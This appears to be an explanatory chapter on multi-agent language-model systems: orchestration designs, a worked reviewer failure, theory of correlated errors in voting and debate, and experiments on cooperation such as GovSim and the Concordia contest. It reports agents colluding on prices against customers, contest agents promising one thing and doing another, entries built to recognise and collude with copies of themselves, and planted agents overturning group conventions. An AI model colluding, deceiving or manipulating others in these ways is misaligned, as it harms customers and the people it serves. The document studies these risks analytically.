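| Arrangement | What the code fixes | What the language model decides |
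| --- | --- | --- |
| Free conversation, as in AutoGen's group chat | The members, their tools and a limit on replies | Who speaks next, how to divide the work and when it is finished |
| Fixed procedure, as in MetaGPT and ChatDev | The roles, the order of the stages and what each stage hands over | The content of each stage |
| Central orchestrator, as in Magentic-One | The available workers and limits on rounds and restarts | The plan, the next worker and whether the team is making progress |
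| Explicit graph, as in an Agent Framework workflow | The permitted routes, the message types and the points of human approval | The content of the messages, and any branch that depends on a model's verdict |

CAMEL is close to free conversation, although its two agents speak in a set order. One plays a user who gives instructions and the other an assistant who carries them out, and their opening prompts are meant to keep them in these roles. Wu and colleagues found that CAMEL failed on most of the problems they tested, mainly because its agents could not run code. They were comparing a rival system with their own, but the explanation is plausible because agents that can only talk must spot a wrong calculation themselves.

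Sirui Hong and colleagues modelled MetaGPT on a software company. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, and an engineer writes the code. ChatDev, which Chen Qian and colleagues introduced the same year, also follows the stages of software development but divides them into conversations between two roles, such as a programmer and a reviewer. A fixed procedure makes it hard for agents to skip the design or the tests, but it also makes the team inflexible. When Wu and colleagues gave MetaGPT a mathematics problem, it started developing software for the problem and usually didn't solve it.

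In Magentic-One, a Microsoft system for tasks involving websites and files, a manager agent called the orchestrator assigns work to the other agents and can change the plan if they get stuck. Microsoft's sample code for the Agent Framework version allows up to 20 rounds, three stalls and two restarts. These limits stop the team from running indefinitely, but a language model judges whether the team has stalled. If the orchestrator misunderstands the task, the other agents may do competent work on the wrong thing.

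The arrangements overlap in practice. One AutoGen application uses an orchestrator that follows a set procedure to answer questions about a supply chain, such as what would happen if supplier 1 stopped shipping to roastery 2. The orchestrator, an agent called the Commander, sends the question to a Writer, which writes code, and then sends the code to a Safeguard. The Commander runs the code only if the Safeguard judges it safe. Wu and colleagues report that the separate Safeguard made the system better at identifying unsafe code.

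A graph suits work whose steps are known in advance, such as processing an expense claim. It is less useful for researching an unfamiliar subject, where the first discovery may change what the team should do next. Microsoft advises using an agent for open-ended tasks and a workflow for well-defined ones. If developers can write an ordinary function for a task, it advises doing that instead.

### Protocols for tools and other agents

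Protocols let agents use tools and work with agents that other people have built. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives developers a common format for describing what a tool does and what input it needs. An agent can connect to a calendar through MCP, discover its function for booking meetings, and call it without code written for that calendar. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, does a similar job between agents. A travel-booking agent built with Agent Framework could ask a hotel's agent for a room even if the hotel used different software. These protocols standardise how agents send requests, but they don't ensure that the answer is correct or that the other party is honest. Microsoft tells developers that they connect to outside systems at their own risk and should review what data they share.

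### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

Suppose a shop owner wants to know her shop's revenue for March. She gives a file of orders to a group chat with a planner, a coder and a reviewer, and a user proxy runs the code. The file has one row for each item sold, and each row repeats the total for its whole order. The messages below are illustrative.

| Message | Sender | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
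| 1 | Owner | A request for the March total, with the location of the file |
| 2 | Planner | A plan that treats each row as one order: keep the March rows and add up the column `order_total` |
| 3 | Coder | A short Python program that follows the plan |
| 4 | Reviewer | Approval, because the program selects the correct month, adds up the planned column and handles empty cells |
| 5 | User proxy | The output of the program, £41,300, with no errors |
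| 6 | Planner | The total for the owner, and the word that ends the chat |

The answer is too high. A £60 order for three items takes up three rows, so the program counts it as £180. The mistake starts in message 2, where the planner treats a guess about the file as a fact. The coder follows the plan correctly, and the reviewer finds that the program matches the plan. The program also runs without errors, because adding up the wrong rows is valid Python.

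The team has a reviewer and a real test of its code, but neither compares the plan with the file. A second reviewer with the same instructions would probably miss the mistake, especially if it used the same language model. Typed routing would confirm only that £41,300 is a number. Human approval would help if the owner remembered that March had been quiet, but she might well trust a figure that a reviewer had already approved. The most dependable remedy is a line of code that checks whether any order number appears more than once.

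The group chat also involves a lot of rereading. Suppose the owner asks for more figures and the chat grows to 20 turns, each of which adds 500 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. If every speaker rereads the whole history, the first reads nothing, the second reads 500 tokens and the last reads 9,500. The total is

$$500 \times (0 + 1 + \dots + 19) = 500 \times 190 = 95{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

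If agents take 20 turns of 500 tokens each and reread all earlier turns before writing, they write 10,000 tokens but read 95,000. The number of tokens read grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so over 40 turns the agents would read 390,000. If the manager also reads the full history before selecting each speaker, the number of tokens read doubles. Many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, so the bill may grow more slowly than the token count.

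A graph in which each agent receives only the previous message would reduce the total the agents read over 20 turns to 9,500 tokens (19 × 500). But the reviewer would then receive the program without the owner's request or the plan, and could check little more than whether the code looked sensible. The developer could send the reviewer the request and the first few rows of the file along with the program. This might add 1,000 tokens, but the reviewer could then notice the repeated order numbers.

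## What theory predicts about errors and coordination in groups of agents

Probability theory can show how much it helps to add an agent, such as a second reviewer for the shop's March revenue, when its mistakes overlap with those of the other agents. The calculations are short, but the results depend heavily on the assumptions about that overlap.

### Majority voting

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. The majority is right if three, four or all five agents are right. There are ten ways to pick the three and five ways to pick the four, so the probability is

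$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

The Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from the eighteenth century, shows that a majority vote approaches 100 per cent accuracy as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently. For example, if five such voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) cites the theorem to support a vote among three programs that classify speakers at council meetings, but acknowledges that all three run on the same model. Their errors overlapped only partly, and the vote still beat each program alone.

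Now suppose that on a random half of the questions, all five agents share a single draw, so that either all are right or all are wrong. On those questions the majority does no better than one agent:

$$0.5 \times 0.837 + 0.5 \times 0.700 = 0.768$$

Voting corrects only the mistakes that agents make independently. If each agent is right 70 per cent of the time, but all the agents give the same answer on half the questions, voting can't help on that half. On the other half, where they err independently, a majority vote approaches 100 per cent accuracy as agents are added. Even an unlimited number of agents would therefore be right only 85 per cent of the time (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7), which is half the improvement voting would bring if all their errors were independent.

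Shared mistakes do more damage when approval must be unanimous. Suppose five reviewers each approve a quarter of faulty programs, and a program goes live only if all five approve it. If they judge independently, about 0.1 per cent of faulty programs get through (0.25⁵). If they give a single shared verdict on half the programs, with the same error rate, and judge the rest independently, about 12.5 per cent get through.

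A single draw is a crude picture of overlap. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a smoother one, in which each agent's judgement combines a factor common to all agents with a factor of its own. If one agent is right with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between the agents' underlying judgements, the error of an unlimited majority is

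$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For agents that are right 80 per cent of the time and a correlation of 0.6, close to the average that Li and Hai measured between open-weight models from different families, the error never falls below about 14 per cent. One agent alone errs 20 per cent of the time.

Agents can make the same mistakes without communicating, because some questions are harder than others. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as one model answers each question more times, the accuracy of a vote among its answers approaches the share of questions on which its most common answer is right. Suppose a model is always right on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and right 40 per cent of the time on each of the others. A single answer is right 70 per cent of the time on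 average, but a vote among many answers is right only about 50 per cent of the time, because the wrong answer almost always wins the vote on the harder questions.

### How many independent people is a simulated crowd worth?

The same problem affects simulated surveys, which usually report averages. Suppose *n* simulated people answer a question, each answer has variance σ², and any two answers have correlation ρ. The variance of their average includes a term for each person and a term for each pair:

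$$\text{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies this formula to agents' correct and incorrect answers. The average of *m* independent answers has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent people who would give an equally precise average:

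$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For 1,000 simulated people and a correlation ρ of 0.05, the effective sample size is 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 20. It would also be about 20 for a million simulated people, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ. If opinion is evenly divided, a survey of 1,000 independent people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, while the simulated survey has one of about 22. A researcher who applied the usual formula to the simulated survey would wrongly report a margin of 3 points, because that formula assumes independent responses.

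Researchers have to measure how strongly simulated people depend on one another. Even an accurate correlation would account only for random variation around the model's own average. If the model makes every simulated voter ten points too liberal in every run, the effective sample size does not reflect this bias.

We also cannot treat the effective size as a number of voters. In the shared-draw example, the correlation between agents is 0.5, so an unlimited group has an effective size of two. But its majority is right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for the majority of three independent agents.

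### Errors in a chain of steps

In a fixed procedure such as MetaGPT's, a mistake at any stage can spoil the result. If ten steps each succeed 95 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds with probability

$$0.95^{10} = 0.599$$

or about 60 per cent. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, use the same rule to show that 100 steps at 99 per cent reliability succeed only 36.6 per cent of the time.

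The rule assumes that nothing corrects an agent's errors. If checks corrected half of them, each step would be 97.5 per cent reliable and the ten-step job would succeed 78 per cent of the time. AutoGen's user proxy provides such a check for code that crashes, but not for a mistake like the one in the March revenue.

The rule also assumes that errors are independent. If failures are concentrated in a few difficult jobs, more jobs finish without an error. In the extreme case, where all ten steps succeed or fail together, 95 per cent of jobs succeed. Shared weaknesses can therefore make a long procedure more reliable than multiplying the steps' success rates would imply, although they hurt a team whose members check one another's answers.

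### Whether debate adds anything to a vote

In a debate, agents first answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and answer again, often for several rounds, before a final vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) argues that this exchange does not change the expected share of correct beliefs.

Their model treats a belief as a tally, which we can picture as an urn of marbles. An agent whose urn holds seven marbles for the right answer and three for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 0.7. After each round it adds one marble for every answer it has seen, including its own. Five agents with identical urns give 3.5 right answers on average, so the expected new belief is

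$$\frac{7 + 3.5}{10 + 5} = 0.7$$

In a single debate, the belief may rise to 0.8 if all five agents were right, or fall to 0.6 if only two were. But the average over many debates stays at 0.7, however many rounds each debate has. This makes the belief a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value.

The final vote can even become slightly less accurate. In this example, the vote is right 83.7 per cent of the time before the debate and 82.6 per cent after one round. All five agents have added the same marbles, so their beliefs rise and fall together. The vote loses more accuracy when the shared belief drops than it gains when the belief rises by the same amount.

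The result holds only if each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears, itself included. This is true when identical agents all hear one another. It can fail when three agents are in a line and the end agents hear only themselves and the middle one. Suppose each agent starts with two marbles and a belief of 0.5, and only one agent, at an end, answers correctly. After one round, their beliefs are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, in order from that agent. The middle agent hears all three, whose average belief is 0.38, so its own belief will tend to fall. But this drift only pulls agents towards their neighbours, regardless of which answer is true.

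A more important assumption is that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. People usually hold debates hoping that a good argument will persuade more listeners than a bad one, but the model assumes this cannot happen. *When Debate Helps* (2026) therefore treats the martingale as a baseline for agents that have no signal favouring the true answer.

Several papers find that debate can help when agents do have such a signal. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents give more weight to confident answers, and their expected belief in the right answer rises if confidence goes with being correct. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) finds a similar rise when each agent criticises what it reads, provided that the criticism tends to favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a proof by Hu and colleagues that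 debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. By the same reasoning, debate should make agents less accurate if they are more confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

The model also assumes a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that a story or slogan has no such list, so the theorem gives no reason to think debate will not improve one.

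The theorem therefore does not fully support the claim by Choi and colleagues that voting "does essentially all the work". It shows that exchanging answers is not enough to improve accuracy, but not how often language models can recognise a better argument. In the researchers' tests, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level on most sets of questions. On formal logic, however, one model's average accuracy fell from 49 to 40 per cent over five rounds, a decline that a martingale does not predict.

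### The case for redundancy

If voting is the useful part of a debate, a developer could drop the debate and have agents vote at every step, as Patel and colleagues propose. Their system splits a job into small steps, gives each step to five agents and groups answers that mean the same thing. It takes the largest group's answer unless the vote is too close, in which case it adds more agents, up to 13.

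If each agent errs 5 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of five agents is wrong only 0.116 per cent of the time. A ten-step job decided this way at each step would succeed 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a single agent. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million steps with 13 agents, which matches the standard set by Six Sigma, a quality-control method developed at Motorola.

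The paper's appendix derives its error rates from the voting formula, which assumes that agents err independently, so that figure is not a count of observed mistakes. For 13 agents, the formula actually gives about one error per million. The system also starts with five votes and adds agents only when the vote is close, so a wrong answer that gets four or five of those first votes is final. With two possible answers, these cases alone would produce about 30 errors per million.

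Patel and colleagues justify independence by pointing to different random seeds and sampling settings, and they recommend using models from different companies. They report that this lowers the correlation between errors to about 0.08. Their own treatment of correlation is the shared draw from the voting example, in which all agents err together on some cases. With a correlation of 0.08 and an error rate of 5 per cent, shared mistakes alone come to

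$$0.08 \times 0.05 = 0.004$$

or 4,000 errors per million. The number depends on the form of the overlap. In Li and Hai's smoother model, the same correlation between errors would leave roughly 600 per million with an unlimited number of agents, which is still far above 3.4.

The paper nevertheless concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This appears to be an algebraic error, because the paper's expression gives the minimum share of cases on which agents must err independently, but the paper presents it as the maximum correlation. With 13 agents, the correct limit under the shared-draw model is about 0.00005.

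The votes are also hard to reconcile with independent errors. About 11 per cent of steps had a contested vote. Five independent agents with a 5 per cent error rate would split three to two, or more evenly, on only about 2.3 per cent of steps. Either the agents erred more than 5 per cent of the time, or their errors were concentrated on difficult steps, which is a form of correlation.

Li and Hai also found that repeated samples from one model made almost identical errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. This conflicts with Patel and colleagues' further assumption that agents that are wrong will give different wrong answers.

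Redundancy is still worthwhile. Even with the shared draw and a correlation of 0.08, five agents cut the error rate from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, and the ten-step job succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. Going from five agents to 13 lowers the error rate only to 0.4 per cent, so the money would probably be better spent on a different kind of check. A split vote can also be a warning. In one of Patel and colleagues' examples, agents disagreed about how serious a security fault was, which prompted a person to review it.

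### When agents have a reason to collude

The agents considered so far share a goal. If two rival shops use agents to set their prices, each agent serves a different owner, and customers would prefer that the agents not cooperate.

Let *C* be a shop's weekly profit when both keep prices high, *D* its profit in a week when it alone undercuts the other, and *N* its profit when both compete, with *D* greater than *C* and *C* greater than *N*. Suppose that if either shop undercuts, both compete in every later week. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a pound of next week's profit relative to a pound today. Colluding is worth at least as much as undercutting if

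$$\frac{C}{1-\delta} \geq D + \frac{\delta N}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

$$\delta \geq \frac{D-C}{D-N}$$

If the shop earns £10,000 from colluding, £16,000 from undercutting and £4,000 from competing, the threshold is 6,000/12,000, or 0.5. At a weight of 0.8, colluding is worth £50,000 today and undercutting is worth £32,000. At a weight of 0.3, undercutting is worth more.

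Collusion is also easier to sustain when shops respond quickly to price cuts. If the other shop needs two weeks to notice and respond, the undercutter collects the higher profit twice and the threshold rises to about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Software that checks a rival's prices every hour cuts this gain to an hour's sales. The agents don't need to exchange messages to collude, because each can see the other's prices.

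Collusion can last when the condition holds, but it may never begin, because competing every week is also stable. Neither shop gains by raising its price alone. The derivation assumes that each agent weighs future profit consistently, which a language model may not do, so only pricing experiments can establish whether such agents collude.

### A classification of multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies failures, including collusion, by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate.

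Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two models that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one on American driving rules, which require pulling over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which they describe as requiring the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows that a shared goal does not guarantee coordination, but it doesn't indicate how often real agents would fail, because the researchers trained the models on conflicting rules.

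In this classification, conflict is any case, hostile or not, where agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one without being worse for another. For example, an assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If everyone's assistant did this, nobody could find a table and the restaurants would be half empty.

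Collusion is cooperation that harms somebody else. The report's example is German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two stations. The algorithms were not language models, but the case shows that the concern is more than theoretical.

The report also lists seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of these failures.

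| Risk factor | How it can cause trouble |
| --- | --- |
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another needs, such as the true condition of a used car. |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group. Similar agents may also fail together. |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition for users favours agents with undesirable habits. |
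| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another's reactions, as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. |
| Commitment and trust | Agents miss a deal that would benefit both because neither can rely on the other's promise. |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has. |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the connections between agents or use many agents at once. |

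The classification is useful because different failures need different remedies. Better communication should help agents that want the same thing, but it could also help two pricing agents collude. Making each agent loyal to its user does not prevent conflict if the users want different things. A developer who tests agents one at a time will miss both the collusion and the conflict.

A classification of failures cannot show how common or serious each one is. A case study shows only that a category has at least one example, and Hammond and colleagues chose theirs as illustrations. They also say that their risk factors overlap and may be incomplete. The mistake in the March revenue, for instance, is hard to place in their three main categories, which concern goals and cooperation, because the agents shared a goal and worked together smoothly. Hammond and colleagues discuss such failures of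 competence under the risk factors. Deciding whether two agents are colluding also means judging whose interests count, because the shops' owners may see the same behaviour as a success.

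## Experiments on cooperation, conventions and collusion among agents

Formulas can show when cooperation benefits agents, but researchers need experiments to find out whether agents cooperate. Most experiments use a mixed-motive setting, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, fishermen who share a lake all want there to be fish next year, but each also wants a large catch today. Researchers change one feature of the setting, such as whether the agents can talk, and compare the results.

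### Five agents and a lake

In GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch. The program then announces the catches, the agents discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake never recovers. A run lasts 12 months.

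The five agents can safely catch 10 tons each from a lake holding 100 tons, because the 50 tons they leave will double to 100. If they catch 12 tons each, they leave 40 tons, which double to 80. The next month they leave 20 tons, which double to 40. In the third month they try to catch 60 tons and empty the lake.

GovSim applies the same arithmetic to a shared pasture and a polluted river. Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in each of the three settings. GPT-4o kept the resource going for all 12 months in eight runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven, GPT-4-turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one. The other models in the main comparison never did. Only two runs separate the top three models, too few to rank them with confidence.

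Many groups failed in the first month, before the agents had a chance to talk. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery simulation with three runs per model and found that the same models passed and failed as in the original study. They also tried GPT-4o-mini, whose agents each caught 20 tons in the first month. The agents divided the lake equally but left no fish, so the failure seems to reflect a lack of foresight more than a lack of fairness.

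Other tests support this reading. When Piatti and colleagues had a model choose a catch without a group, the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the resource going for longer, and their scores accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in average survival time. General ability could explain both results, but a model that can't work out the sustainable limit will struggle to keep to it.

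Discussion helped the groups that survived long enough to have one. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models that had succeeded in more than 10 per cent of runs, overuse rose by 22 per cent. Nothing else changed, so the discussion must have made the difference, but the comparison doesn't show which part of it mattered. The agents may have valued each other's promises, or they may have used the discussion as a second chance to calculate the limit. Letting each agent write private notes instead of talking would help separate these explanations.

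The cooperation was also fragile. In another test with GPT-4o, four agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In some runs the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less, but they could not force it to.

### "What if everybody does that?"

Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on universalisation, the moral principle that asks what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups given this warning survived four months longer on average.

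That sentence contains the sustainable limit, so an agent could copy the number without considering the principle. In the reproduction by Curvo and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's groups went from surviving one month to surviving all 12, and the agents caught exactly 10 tons each month. A prompt that gave the limit without mentioning everybody else would have been a useful control.

Curvo and colleagues also changed the story but kept the mathematics the same. Their agents shared a house where rubbish piled up, and each had to spend time and resources removing it. Of the 11 models tested in both versions, three survived every run with fish and eight survived every run with rubbish. Agents discussed taking turns in the house but never at the lake.

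Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion as one explanation, meaning the tendency to take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also point out that people often share chores by rota, and a language model's training data will include many examples. The second explanation seems more likely because rotas appear in the agents' discussions.

A survival rate depends on the story as well as the model, and a different story can change it greatly. Translating the fishery story into Japanese made little difference by comparison.

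Agents in mixed groups can correct each other. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived every run. In one conversation, the GPT-4o-mini agent, which had caught 20 tons, agreed to catch 10 after another agent explained the danger. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted the full year. With three, the lake collapsed in the first month, too early for advice to help.

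### Newer models under new rules

Several newer models manage a shared resource well when all agents have equal power. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four agents a pool of 120 dollars that doubles after each round, up to its original size. In one version, a boss moves last and sees what the others took, but has the same 30-dollar limit. In another, a king moves last and can take everything that remains. The table gives the percentage of runs that lasted all 12 rounds.

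| Model | Equal power | With a boss | With a king |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure is based on five runs, and Borah set the model's sampling temperature to zero, so some runs may be nearly identical. The boss version gives a cleaner comparison because it leaves the limit unchanged. The king version also lets one agent ruin the pool alone, so the same slight tendency to overuse it does far more damage. GPT-5's fall from 100 per cent to zero therefore doesn't prove that power made its agents greedier.

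The results also depend on how the designer measures cooperation. Borah's efficiency score is highest when agents take as much as the pool can sustain, but agents also earn a share of whatever they leave behind, and the group earns most if nobody takes anything. When agents had equal power, GPT-5 had a perfect efficiency score and a total pay-off of 925 dollars, while GPT-4o scored 0.81 but earned 1,052 dollars.

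Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, reused the GovSim lake scenario and let the agents make laws. Agents propose rules as short Python programs, a checker previews the effects, and a majority vote enacts them. Each agent needs 7 tons of fish a round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each.

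When the lake could feed everyone, 75 per cent of groups with laws reached the end with nobody starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of groups without laws. This is weak evidence that self-government helped, because after Rehm corrected for making six such comparisons, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can sustain a catch of 28 tons, enough for four agents. Only one group in 40 avoided starvation, even with laws. Agents often proposed removing a member, but they passed only 1.6 per cent of the bills whose preview named that member. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, mostly because agents shared the reserve and kept everyone. Letting the models reason at length before acting raised the success rate to the same level, but here every successful group removed members.

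Rehm then took one removal law from a run and edited its code so that the removal happened either at once or in a later round. Agents approved the immediate version, whose preview named the victim, 8 per cent of the time, and the delayed version, whose preview named nobody, 55 per cent of the time. Two-thirds of the voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most of them had noticed it.

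Adding one sentence could also reverse an agent's vote on its own removal. In the harshest version, agents accepted removal 34 per cent of the time with no added sentence, 91 per cent after a reminder of their duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent after advice to follow their own interests. They reported ethical concern on more than 90 per cent of ballots in every condition, so their stated concern barely predicted their votes. Rehm concludes that the agents have almost no stable disposition towards sacrifice. Rehm acknowledges that each ballot test used only one law, but the differences between conditions were large.

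Results from simpler games vary just as much. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 71 per cent of the time across ten games. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), it cooperated 57 per cent of the time, close to the rates for Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, and the partner's strategy had by far the largest effect. The two studies used different games and partners, so their figures don't conflict, but neither figure is a general cooperation rate for the model.

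Groups that fish sustainably may also be recalling a well-known lesson from their training data. Economists have written about shared fisheries for decades, and newer models may have been trained on text about GovSim itself. Recall is less useful when the story or the distribution of power changes, and those changes altered the results most.

### The Concordia Contest

A contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, tested whether agents could cooperate with new partners in new situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final agents.

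Teams submitted only a scaffold, the code that prepares a model's input and uses its output. Each agent could call its model only a limited number of times per step. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by paying for a better one. But the scores are weak evidence of how the same scaffolds would perform with a stronger model.

The contest used five environments.

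| Environment | What the agents do | Where their interests conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pub coordination | Friends choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Each has a favourite, but they want to be together |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices | Both gain from a sale, but each wants a better price |
| State formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Both need defending, and each elder must satisfy the villagers |
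| Labour action | Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages | A strike needs numbers, but a worker who stays in earns a wage |
| Reality show | Contestants talk and then play short games | Breaking a promise can pay |

In resident mode, the team's agent controlled most of the characters in a scenario, and agents written by the organisers controlled a few. In visitor mode, the team's agent controlled only a minority. The organisers' agents included naive altruists, stubborn characters and others that cooperated only if their partners did. Residents have to keep cooperating when a stubborn agent joins them, while a visitor has to work out the local customs and fit in.

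Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the evaluation used 14 new ones with different places, times and partners, so teams could not tailor an agent to the test. Vezhnevets and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the contest, compare this approach to supervised learning, where testing on unseen data is standard.

The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the worst possible result in a scenario to the best. Scores varied widely, and in one scenario the average approached 0.9. Only five submissions did significantly better than the organisers' simple "rational agent", and most did about as well or worse. The leading submission had an Elo rating of 1,588, against 1,477 for the rational agent. On the scale used in chess, the higher-rated player would win about 65 per cent of the time with that gap.

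The top five submissions and the rational agent then played one another. The winner looked for common ground between the other agents while considering its own expected profit. The submission that had led the first stage chose a personality to counter each opponent. It ranked last by Elo, below the rational agent, but fourth of the six by three other ranking methods.

The winner's position in the first stage is just as unstable, ranging from second to thirteenth depending on the method Smith and colleagues used to combine the results. The low average score is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the best agents.

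Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents needed to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the rational agent mainly in persuasion, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

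The organisers assigned the labels in advance, so they could not fit them to the results, but a label's score is hard to separate from the difficulty of the environments it applies to. Persuasion applies to every environment except haggling, and convention following applies only to the reality show. A low score for convention following could mean that the reality show was hard for some other reason.

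To define cooperation, Smith and colleagues divided the possible strategies into cooperative and uncooperative ones in advance and designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides. They argue that this avoids comparing one agent's welfare with another's, which is notoriously difficult. However, an agent with a different but reasonable idea of cooperation could lose points.

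Cooperation can be hard to judge from a record of haggling. In one, a merchant named Maeve claimed to have paid two coins each for some bruised apples, offered them at one and a half, and then came down to one and a quarter. A language model's summary of her behaviour praised her adaptability and "cooperative intent". She may have been bluffing about the cost, but if she wasn't, she was offering to sell at a loss.

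Two teams tried to exploit resident mode by designing agents to recognise copies of themselves or likely colluders. Such an agent could do well with these partners without learning to cooperate with strangers, but the two entries ranked only 20th and 23rd of 26 by Elo.

The organisers caution that the poor results may reflect overfitting more than a limit on what language models can do, since several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios. They also report that Gemma 2 sometimes produced text unrelated to the task, and that participants often found that an agent promised one thing and did another.

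### How agents settle on a convention

People in a town can all come to use the same name for a new square without holding a meeting. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), a study by Ashery and colleagues later published in *Science Advances*, tested whether agents also form shared conventions without negotiating them.

In the naming game, the program pairs agents at random, and each agent picks a name from a list. The two gain points if their names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes its recent choices, its partners' choices and the pay-offs, but nothing about the wider population. Groups still settled on one name, even when the researchers varied the simulation's settings.

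More surprisingly, a group could consistently favour one name even when its members showed no preference individually. Ashery and colleagues measured individual preference in agents with no memory of earlier rounds, so an agent that showed none could still respond unevenly to experience. Suppose that after a mismatch, agents that had picked M stay with it 60 per cent of the time, while agents that had picked Q switch to M half the time. Then 55 per cent of the agents in mismatched pairs will pick M next. The lead is small, but it can grow as agents meet more partners who use M.

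The individual test therefore rules out an initial preference for one name, but not a bias in how each agent learns, which a developer who tested only fresh agents would miss.

The choice of names matters too. With Q and M, all 40 groups settled on M, and with Alice and Bob, all 40 settled on Alice. With F and J, 24 of 40 settled on F. The study counts this as a collective bias, but 40 fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they preferred A from the start, so in that case the group's choice had an obvious source in the agents' own preferences. Repeating a test with different names is a small robustness audit, a check on whether a result survives incidental changes.

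Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a rival name. A large enough minority of these agents could overturn the established convention, and the size needed varied widely between models. The same process could help a group drop a bad habit or let an attacker impose one.

### When cooperation harms the customer

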